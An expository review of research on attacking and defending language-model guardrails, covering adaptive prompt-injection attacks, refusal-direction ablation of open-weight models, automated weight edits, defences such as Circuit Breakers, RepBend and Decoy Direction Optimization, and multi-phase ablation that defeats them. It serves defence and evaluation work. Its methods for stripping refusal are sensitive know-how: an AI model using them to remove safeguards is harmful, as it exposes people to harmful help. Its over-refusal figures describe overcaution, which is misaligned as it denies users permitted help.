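# Adaptive multi-phase attacks on language model guardrails and the reporting of worst-case attack success rates

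## Guardrails, attack success rates and attackers who know the defence

A guardrail is any trained behaviour or added component meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help. The most familiar is refusal, where the model declines a request such as one for help with a crime. Other guardrails are added around the model, such as filters that screen requests or protective instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Researchers test guardrails by attacking them, and they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered while the model is under attack. How well a low ASR indicates a strong guardrail depends on the attack used.

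Two defences against prompt injection did far worse against an adaptive attack than against fixed ones. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads on a user's behalf, and the attack succeeds if the model carries them out. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, and measured success rates as low as 1%. They then used a search program to rewrite the attack text repeatedly based on the defended model's responses, and the success rate rose above 95% for both defences. A similar gap appears when the attacker alters the model's internals rather than the text. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed,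 Diab and Smith (2026) report an attack success rate of 1.8% for their defence under a standard attack and a worst case of 65% under an adaptive one.

### How a success rate comes about

An ASR needs a list of harmful requests, the model's responses to them under some attack, and a judge, which may be a person or a classifier. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ requests, $y_i^a$ for the response under attack $a$, and let $J$ equal 1 if the judge sees harmful compliance and 0 if not. Then

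$$\mathrm{ASR}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i^a).$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give a typical example of an attack success rate in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They edited the weights of several open chat models to suppress refusal, gave the models the 159 standard test requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used HarmBench's own classifier to judge the answers. The attack success rate for Llama-2 7B was 22.6%, or 36 of the 159 requests.

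In another experiment, on 100 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the same researchers used two judges. One looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other, Llama Guard 2, is a model trained to detect harmful content. They wanted both because phrase matching detects only memorised refusals, so it counts incoherent output as a non-refusal even though that output helps nobody.

Even with the requests and the judge fixed, the attack success rate can depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt. That is sensible for a hosted service, but Arditi and colleagues pointed out that someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. Without it, the success rate rose from 22.6% to 79.9% for Llama-2 7B and from 4.4% to 62.9% for Llama-2 70B. The rates for the Qwen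 models changed little, with Qwen 7B going from 79.2% to 74.8%. The lower Llama figures are correct for models run with the system prompt, but they understate how often an attacker who can remove it would succeed.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change. Open weights matter so much here mainly because the person running the model decides which filters and instructions to keep, and can edit the model itself. When a company hosts the model instead, it can filter the traffic, watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) noted in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attacker with the weights could train away the safety behaviour without needing clever prompts.

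### What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend

Security researchers state their assumptions about attackers in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model typically covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that a defence without one makes a claim that is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Attackers must also keep to the threat model when they test a defence's claim. If a designer claims protection against small changes to an image, an attack that makes large changes may be interesting, but it does not refute the claim.

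An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters and can observe its internal states. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs or only the final text. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which key parts such as the moderation model stay hidden.

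An attacker's access to the model does not determine whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, or adjusts it in response to how the defended model behaves. An attacker with all of the model's parameters may still run a static attack, and many published evaluations are of this kind. A multi-phase attack is an adaptive attack that repeats: the attacker changes the model, measures it again, and makes a further change.

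Researchers disagree about the attack budget, meaning the queries, computation or time that an attacker may use. Jain and colleagues proposed counting model evaluations, and limited their own attacks to 513,000. They reasoned that attacks on text already take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, so a defence that increases this further is worth having. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day should not be considered truly secure. For open-weight models, the stricter assumption looks safer, because the attacker works in private, where nobody can limit or detect the attempts, and everyone else can copy one person's successful edit without repeating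 the work.

The convention of assuming that attackers know the defence goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that evaluators should assess a defence as if the attacker knew its full design. The defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets that standard, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

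Defenders can keep very few secrets of this kind in a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets whatever the defender built into them, and the defender cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded. Many real attackers will never read the paper behind a defence, but they do not need to if someone who has read it publishes a tool.

### Why passing a test proves so little

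Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an asymmetry between the two sides. To show that a defence fails, one working attack is enough. To show that it holds, the defender would have to rule out every attack that the threat model allows. Suppose that $T$ is the set of all those attacks and $S$ the handful that the evaluators tried. Then

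$$\max_{a \in S} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \sup_{a \in T} \mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

Readers want to know the right side (the least upper bound over all permitted attacks), but a study can measure only the left side. Adding attacks to $S$ can raise the measured maximum but never lower it, so the highest ASR in a study is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could reach.

Running more random tests does not reliably expose rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary who looks for one may find it quickly.

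A defence that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023 shows how hard it is to interpret a failed attack. Automated attacks of the time appended strings of gibberish to a request, so the researchers added a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The filter caught nearly all the fixed attack strings. The researchers then took the filter into account and searched for strings that were both effective and fluent, but the attack soon became useless as they put more weight on fluency. Shorter strings succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, compared with 32% for strings of the original length, and about a third of the shorter strings passed the stricter version of the filter. The defence still held up overall, but it flagged nearly one harmless request in ten.

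Jain and colleagues left open whether the perplexity filter was strong or the search was weak, and tied their result to the search methods then available. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues judged automated text attacks to be slow, expensive and routinely worse than skilled people working by trial and error. The filter may still have been useful, but the failure of an automated search in 2023 is weak evidence for any defence.

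### The refusal direction

Much recent work on open-weight models concerns a weakness that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is an arrow in that space, called the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

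They then tested whether the arrow affects the models' behaviour. When they removed the component of the activations along the arrow, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests gave unsafe answers. When they added the arrow, models began to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. An attacker can also make the removal, called refusal ablation, permanent by editing the weights. This requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, so refusal is easy to remove from an undefended open model.

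Later researchers questioned whether a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently, as well as cones, regions in which every direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports in its survey of earlier work that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model may still recognise a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed refusal.

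In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of vague or impossible requests.

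Language may also matter. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian is close to the English one, while the direction for Bashkir is almost at a right angle to it. Part of this difference may come from the choice of layer, since the Bashkir signal peaks in later layers than the one used for the comparison.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed in two fairly small models the original finding that one direction is enough to switch safety refusals on or off. They also found that other distinct directions can do so about equally well. (When the model has been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together do not capture the behaviour.) A defence that shields or disguises one direction may therefore look excellent against an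 attacker who estimates a direction once and removes it, but the same attacker could estimate again and find another.

### The same lesson in image classification

Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detection methods they examined. One detector flagged 98.5% of manipulated pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who targeted the defended network directly succeeded 100% of the time, with changes to the image that were only about 10% larger on average.

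A year later Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a leading machine learning conference whose designers all claimed white-box robustness. Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient to find the small change to an image that will hurt the classifier most. Seven of the nine defences broke or hid the gradient but left the classifier's weak spots in place. The researchers reconstructed the gradient by other means and defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. They also listed symptoms of a faulty test, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, which should be impossible if the white-box attack is any good. But adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, kept 47% accuracy in their tests, and they did not dispute its designers' claims.

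By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen recent defences they tested. In their explanation, designers had often reused an attack that others had adapted to an earlier defence, without working out what their own defence required, even though the tools for a proper test already existed. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

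Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automatically runs four different attacks without any tuning and takes the worst case over them. They applied it, or a version that needs slightly more computation, to more than 50 models from 35 papers, and all but one proved less robust than their designers had reported. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack, which reduces the conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, also adopted it as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models and gave each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best accuracy estimate known from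 any source.

Researchers did not carry these habits over to language models. Nasr and colleagues complain that many designers went back to testing against fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran generic attack programs without adapting them, and they consider the state of adaptive evaluation worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Testing is also harder now because inventive people still find attacks on language models that algorithms miss. With image classifiers, an algorithm that needed little computation beat any human attacker, so a good test mostly required writing the right code.

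## Two kinds of defence for open weights: weight edits and safety finetuning

Users can discard any filter or prompt around an open-weight model, so a lasting defence has to be in the weights. One kind, safety finetuning, trains the model further to make its refusals harder to remove. The other, a post-hoc defence, changes a finished model without retraining it, for example by editing a few of its weights. Muhamed and colleagues argue that finetuning is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new release and every altered copy that people share. They designed Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) as a cheap edit to replace finetuning, and compared it with several trained defences.

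### How the trained defences work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to produce refusals, but the internal states that lead to harmful answers are still there for an attacker who gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt those states directly. They used one set of texts that puts the model into harmful states and a second set, mostly ordinary conversations, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Write $h_0(x)$ for the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h(x)$ for those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a text to preserve $x_r$, the loss is

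$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(h(x_s), h_0(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

The first loss term makes the activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Training starts with only the first term and ends with both weighted equally.

A model that already refuses well rarely enters a harmful state when it reads a harmful request. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted many of the requests from their training texts and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the texts used to preserve the model's behaviour, so that training would not damage its existing refusals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate of an attack that manipulates the activations directly, and so resembles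 refusal ablation, fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) carries over the idea of training an image classifier on attacked images, but the attack falls on the model's activations and leaves its input alone. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, a program searches for a small change $\delta_i$ to the activations that makes the model likely to give a harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ to request $x_i$. The model then trains to give the harmless answer $y_i$ despite that change:

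$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta), \tilde{y}_i\bigr), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i), y_i\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model before the attacked activations, $g$ is the rest, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with adversarial training on the model's input. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer for it succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training alone, and 6.8% after the combined method. The combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone.

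Much of that extra computation goes into the search for $\delta_i$. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) avoided this search by using refusal ablation as the training attack. They chose it after finding that four kinds of prompt attack on three models each moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. Restoring the refusal component to its usual level largely stopped the attacks from working. Their method, ReFAT, repeatedly estimates the refusal direction from a fresh sample of requests, removes that direction while the model reads harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model then has to rely on other signs that a request is harmful.

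RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, is closer to Circuit Breakers. Its loss has four terms:

- one keeps the activations on safe text near the original;
- one pushes the activations on unsafe text as far from the original as possible;
- one makes the activations on different unsafe texts resemble each other, so that the model refuses consistently and does not produce random output;
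- one keeps the model's word probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

The push in the second term has no stopping point, whereas the one in Circuit Breakers ends at a right angle.

### How DDO adds a decoy

DDO leaves the refusal direction alone and interferes with the attacker's estimate of it, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose that refusal contributes an average shift of size $c$ along a direction $\hat{r}$. The defender adds a shift of average size $D$ on harmful requests, along a direction $\hat{u}$ at a right angle to $\hat{r}$. The attacker now measures

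$$d = c\,\hat{r} + D\,\hat{u}, \qquad \cos(d, \hat{r}) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + D^2}} .$$

If the decoy shift is ten times the refusal shift, the cosine is about 0.1, so the attacker removes a direction that is nearly all decoy.

Muhamed and colleagues produce the shift with neurons that the model already has. In many current models, each neuron takes two readings of the incoming activations, passes one of them through a gate, and multiplies the results. DDO picks neurons that contribute little to the model's output and makes both of their readings measure the refusal component, $a$. The neuron then writes an amount proportional to

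$$g(a) = \beta a^2 \sigma(\beta a)$$

along the decoy direction, where $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the gate and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a reading of 3 gives 8.6 and a reading of −3 gives only 0.4. Harmful requests therefore set off a large decoy signal, and requests on the other side of zero set off very little. The edits become part of the released weights, so the model runs no more slowly than before.

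Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as needing no finetuning, which is accurate for the base model because its weights stay frozen. They do use gradient training to choose the decoy directions, on 256 prompts, half of them harmful. Four losses guide it:

- The refusal loss rewards refusals of harmful requests.
- The retention loss penalises changes in the model's output on harmless ones.
- The confusion loss simulates the attack during training. It estimates a direction on the defended model, removes it, and penalises any change this makes to the output.
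- The first-token loss makes the model more likely to begin with a word of refusal than with a word like "Sure". Without it, the model could satisfy the other losses by starting to comply and changing course halfway through the sentence.

Most of the protection comes from this training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 72.3% with decoys pointing in random directions and 1.8% with the full method. Removing the confusion loss from the full method raised the rate to 43.2%, removing the first-token loss raised it to 41.8%, and removing the retention loss raised it to 22.4%.

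### Why linear edits failed

Muhamed and colleagues also tried simpler edits without a gate. One added a decoy in fixed proportion to the refusal component, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. Rotating the refusal direction to a new position gave 68%, and a small edit that sent harmful activations towards random targets gave 86%. In each case the attacker estimated the direction afresh on the defended model. (These three rates come from a single judge, so they are not directly comparable with the averages over three judges elsewhere in the study.)

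A decoy in fixed proportion to the refusal component can be removed along with it. If two harmful requests have refusal components of 1 and 3, and the decoy is ten times as large, then plotted as (refusal, decoy) the requests are at (1, 10) and (3, 30). Both points are on one line through the origin, so an attacker who removes that direction removes both components. If the decoy instead grows with the square of the refusal component, say as five times the square, the requests are at (1, 5) and (3, 45). No line through the origin contains both points, so removing any one direction leaves part of at least one request.

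The example explains why the proportional decoy fails, but it does not prove that a gated one will succeed. It also shows that a low cosine between the estimate and the refusal direction is not enough for a decoy to work, since the failed linear decoy also has a cosine of about 0.1.

### Results on Llama-3

The main comparison uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and six trained defences, all checkpoints released publicly by their developers or others. The ablation column averages results over two versions of a single-pass refusal ablation and two benchmarks. In the weight-edit attack, a program tries 200 ways of editing the weights, and the table gives the result for the most successful one. The last column gives the share of prompts that the model fully answers, out of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

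| Defence | No attack (ASR) | Refusal ablation (ASR) | Automated weight edit (ASR) | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 11.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| DDO | 0.4% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
| DDO with over-refusal repair | 0.4% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 99.2% |
| ReFAT | 0.0% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
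| LAT | 0.0% | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |

Against refusal ablation, DDO is about as good as the best trained defence. Muhamed and colleagues report that the result varies by about one percentage point depending on which prompts the attacker samples, so the gap between 1.1% and 1.8% is within that variation. Two other trained defences, which use contrastive losses, did somewhat worse, at 7.7% and 18.1%.

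The weight-edit attack changes the ranking of the defences. ReFAT and LAT offered almost no protection against it, although both had kept the success rate of ablation below 7%. The weight-edit attack succeeded 1.3% of the time against RepBend, 18% against DDO and 24% against Circuit Breakers. The gap between DDO and Circuit Breakers is less certain than the gap between RepBend and DDO, because results varied by about three points when the program repeated its search.

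Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend did better because gradient training spreads refusal across many parameters, while a small edit is easier to locate. That may be true of RepBend, but LAT and ReFAT also used gradient training and collapsed, so finetuning alone is not enough to spread refusal. The researchers also built a version of DDO with extra edits in places the program does not modify, and it did much worse, at 58.7%.

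A single pass can also remove several directions. Against the version of DDO with one shared reading of the refusal component, the success rate rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% for sixteen and 79% for thirty-two, on one benchmark and with one judge. The undefended model's rate on the same test was 80%. DDO's low single-pass rate therefore depends on the attacker removing only a few directions. The 65% worst case under repeated attack is for a different version of DDO, which has eight varied readings and had a single-pass rate of 0.1%.

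An attacker who knows about DDO might try to find the decoy neurons and switch them off. Muhamed and colleagues tested three simple ways of doing so, and the ablation that followed succeeded between 4% and 17% of the time. Using more prompts did not help the attacker much, as the rate stayed between 6% and 12% with 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind. These tests are limited, however. The researchers acknowledge that the edited neurons carry an unusual statistical signature. They propose a way to disguise it, but none of the models they tested used the disguise.

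Their threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot get the original checkpoint. This fails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because the undefended model is public, and anyone can remove its refusals from that version instead. A defence of this kind is useful for a new model if the developer applies it before the first release, but hardening a copy of an already public model stops only attackers who would not look for the original.

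### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence can achieve a low rate by making the model useless. LAT comes close to doing this to Llama-3, which then answers only 20.8% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. With ReFAT, it answers 60.4%. The test counts partial answers as refusals, but the undefended model still answers 94.8%.

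By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B with LAT answered 99.8% of harmless requests. They wrote their own harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The two groups may also have tested different models. Muhamed and colleagues credit their LAT baseline to an earlier paper by Casper and colleagues, who used a version in which the attack pushes the model away from good answers without aiming at a particular bad one. The 20.8% therefore describes one checkpoint on one test, not latent adversarial training in general.

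Zou and colleagues included XSTest, the same benchmark of look-alike prompts, among the texts to preserve when they trained Circuit Breakers. If Muhamed and colleagues tested that checkpoint, its high score of 95.6% partly reflects prompts it had already seen. On 500 non-toxic requests from real users, Zou and colleagues found that the refusal rate for Llama-3 rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

DDO itself causes some over-refusal, which Muhamed and colleagues reduce with another weight edit. They estimate a direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, and remove it from some of the weights. This raised the share of look-alikes that the model answered from 91.6% to 99.2% without weakening the defence against ablation.

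### Other model families

Muhamed and colleagues then tested the defences on five more model families. They retrained Circuit Breakers, RepBend, LAT and ReFAT themselves instead of using public checkpoints, with three to five configurations for each defence and model. The table gives the success rate of single-pass refusal ablation.

| Model | None | Circuit Breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | DDO |
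|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

DDO is the only defence that keeps the attack success rate below 10% on every model. Several of LAT's zeros are worthless as evidence of a successful defence, because its conversation scores show that the Yi and Qwen3 models had essentially stopped working. The Yi model answered only 0.4% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the Qwen3 model answered none.

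The zeros for Circuit Breakers and RepBend on Yi are also misleading because plain requests work better than the attack. With no attack, judges counted 50.3% of harmful requests as answered by the Circuit Breakers model and 44.3% by the RepBend model, compared with 27.0% for the undefended one. A worst-case rate that included plain requests would be 50.3% for Circuit Breakers on Yi and 5.0% for DDO. ReFAT is arguably the best defence on Yi, with 0.3% of harmful requests answered without an attack, although its conversation score fell from 7.92 to 6.60 out of 10.

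Judges also found that the Circuit Breakers version of Llama-3 answered more plain requests than the undefended model. Zou and colleagues found the opposite in their own test, where the rate fell from 12.4% to 1.2% with circuit breakers. One possible reason is that circuit breakers can interrupt an answer with incoherent text where another model would decline politely, and some judges may count that text as compliance.

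The comparison across families probably favours DDO. Muhamed and colleagues ran up to 30 trials per model for DDO, 15 for each of two ways of writing the decoy into the weights, but only three to five for each rival. They chose the best rival configuration solely by its success rate under ablation, which can favour a broken model, whereas for DDO they also tried to limit the loss of harmless answers. They also applied the Circuit Breakers loss to a different part of the network from the one Zou and colleagues used.

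Zou and colleagues' Circuit Breakers model for an earlier Mistral-7B held an activation attack to 6.2%, whereas the retrained version allowed 35.2% under ablation. The attacks and model versions differ, so the comparison is not proof, but it is a reason to doubt that the retrained rivals were at their best. Muhamed and colleagues did try to improve them. When the first three configurations all did badly, they doubled the training steps and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to propose another configuration. Neither step changed the results much.

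The researchers also ran DDO alone on seven more models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Ablation succeeded 1% to 8% of the time, according to one judge. This is good evidence that DDO transfers to other models, but not that it beats a trained defence on them.

### What the defences cost

Muhamed and colleagues claim that DDO is 30 to 450 times faster to apply than the trained defences. One DDO run takes about 2 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, while one training run takes about 1 hour for Circuit Breakers and 15 hours for LAT. They state that these figures are for a single configuration and exclude the search for a good one.

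That search changes the ratio greatly, because DDO used many more trials. Thirty trials at 2 minutes each take an hour, which the table compares with three or five runs of each rival.

| Defence | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Cost relative to 30 DDO trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1 hour | 3 hours | 5 hours | 3 to 5 times |
| RepBend | 5 hours | 15 hours | 25 hours | 15 to 25 times |
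| ReFAT | 8 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | 24 to 40 times |
| LAT | 15 hours | 45 hours | 75 hours | 45 to 75 times |

When search is counted for both methods, DDO takes about 3 to 75 times less compute. The upper figures are slightly low, because the doubled configuration uses as much compute as two ordinary runs. For the seven additional models, however, Muhamed and colleagues report that tuning took only about 10 minutes each, enough time for about five full runs. If 10 minutes is enough for a new model, DDO takes 18 to 450 times less compute than three to five training runs.

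The training times are also open to question. Zou and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers in 20 minutes on one A100, a third of the time that Muhamed and colleagues list, with the same number of steps and the same batch size. At that speed, three training runs take an hour, the same as thirty DDO trials, and a single run with a known recipe takes less. The gap is smaller for LAT, where Sheshadri and colleagues report that every training run in their study took less than 12 hours.

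Testing adds compute time for every method. The full set of ablation tests takes about 5 minutes, longer than a DDO run, and one weight-edit search takes 30 to 60 minutes. A developer who ran 30 DDO trials, with the full ablation tests after each, would need about three and a half hours in total. DDO still clearly takes less compute time than RepBend, ReFAT and LAT, but the difference from Circuit Breakers may be small or nonexistent.

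### Other cheap defences

Muhamed and colleagues tested 14 post-hoc edits besides DDO. They ran eight methods, including DDO, on seven models, and only DDO kept ablation's success rate below 10% on every model. Some of the other edits broke the model's ability to write. One changed how strongly the model favours certain opening words and cut ablation's success rate to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

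Zou and colleagues tried a different lightweight approach, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations and stops the answer when it detects harmful content. On Llama-3, the better of two such classifiers cut the average attack success rate over five test conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for Circuit Breakers. The attackers in that test did not know about the classifier. The classifier also runs as a separate component, so someone with the weights could leave it out.

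*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah et al., 2025) presents another defence that directly targets refusal ablation, which is commonly called "abliteration". Muhamed and colleagues say this defence still requires finetuning, and they did not include it in their comparison. They describe DDO as, to their knowledge, the first post-hoc defence against refusal ablation that does not train the base model.

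## What happens when the attack is repeated in phases

The low success rates for refusal ablation in the last section come from an attacker who estimates a direction once, removes it and stops. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who then measures the altered model again, removes any new direction they find, and repeats the process for up to eight phases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the repeated attack reached a success rate of at least 58% against every defence in the experiment, compared with 73% against the undefended model.

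### How the phases work

The first phase is ordinary refusal ablation. A defended model may still refuse afterwards, either because the estimated direction was mostly decoy or because refusal also depends on signals that the estimate missed. In the second phase, the attacker repeats the measurement with the first direction still removed, so the new estimate reflects the model's current behavior. The attacker keeps only the part of the new direction perpendicular to the first, and removes both together. By phase 8, the model has up to eight directions removed in each layer.

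Repeating the measurement seems to matter more than the number of directions removed. In a separate test, Muhamed and colleagues removed eight directions at once from a DDO model with eight varied readings of the refusal component, and the attack succeeded 8% of the time. Eight phases of measuring and removing succeeded 65% of the time against a similar model. The comparison is rough because removing a single direction already succeeded 14% of the time against one model and 0% against the other.

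The attacker can stop at any phase and keep the best result. If $A_t$ is the attack success rate after phase $t$, the worst case is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \max_{1 \le t \le 8} A_t .$$

A single judge, Llama Guard 2, decided which harmful requests the model had answered. At each phase the researchers also ran MT-Bench, in which the model answers 80 ordinary conversation questions and GPT-4 scores its answers from 1 to 10. They ran it because each removal can damage the model, and a model that writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker. The attack involves no randomness, and three identical runs produced the same directions.

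### The success rate at each phase

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Phase 0 is the model before any removal. "DDO, rank 8" is the version with eight varied readings, and "tuned" marks a second version with separately chosen settings.

| Defence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 73 | 64 | 47 | 34 | 63 | 69 | 69 | 59 | 73 |
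| RepBend | 0 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| ReFAT | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 60 | 46 | 60 |
| DDO, rank 8 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 28 | 29 | 65 | 56 | 49 | 53 | 65 |
| Circuit Breakers | 32 | 0 | 32 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 66 | 63 | 65 | 75 |
| DDO, rank 8, tuned | 1 | 0 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 52 | 46 | 66 | 75 | 75 |

After one phase, all five defended models look secure, with attack success rates between 0% and 4%. But their worst-case rates range from 58% to 75%, compared with 73% for the undefended model. That 73% is a little low, since a single-pass attack scored 80% with the same judge elsewhere in the study. Even with 80% as the baseline, the defences mainly delay the attacker.

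The trained defences differ considerably in how long they delay the attacker. Circuit Breakers, which had the lowest single-pass rate among them, failed first, with the attack success rate rising from 0% at phase 1 to 75% at phase 3. The rates for RepBend and the first DDO version stayed within ten points of each other for four phases, reaching 28% and 29%, but at phase 5 they were 43% for RepBend and 65% for DDO. RepBend and DDO would therefore be real obstacles to an attacker with time for only four phases, but Circuit Breakers would not.

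ReFAT stayed below 10% through phase 6 and then jumped to 60%. A study that stopped at six phases would have reported a worst case of 9% and ranked ReFAT far ahead of everything else. The rate for the tuned DDO version was still rising when the experiment ended after eight phases, so 75% is probably not its maximum. Muhamed and colleagues suggest testing longer runs, attacks that remove several directions jointly at each step, and ways of estimating directions other than comparing averages.

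On the undefended model, the first removal accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, so extra phases add little. Further removals lower the success rate to 34% before it recovers. An evaluator who reported only the final phase would therefore understate the attack's success rate by 14 points on this model and by 16 on RepBend.

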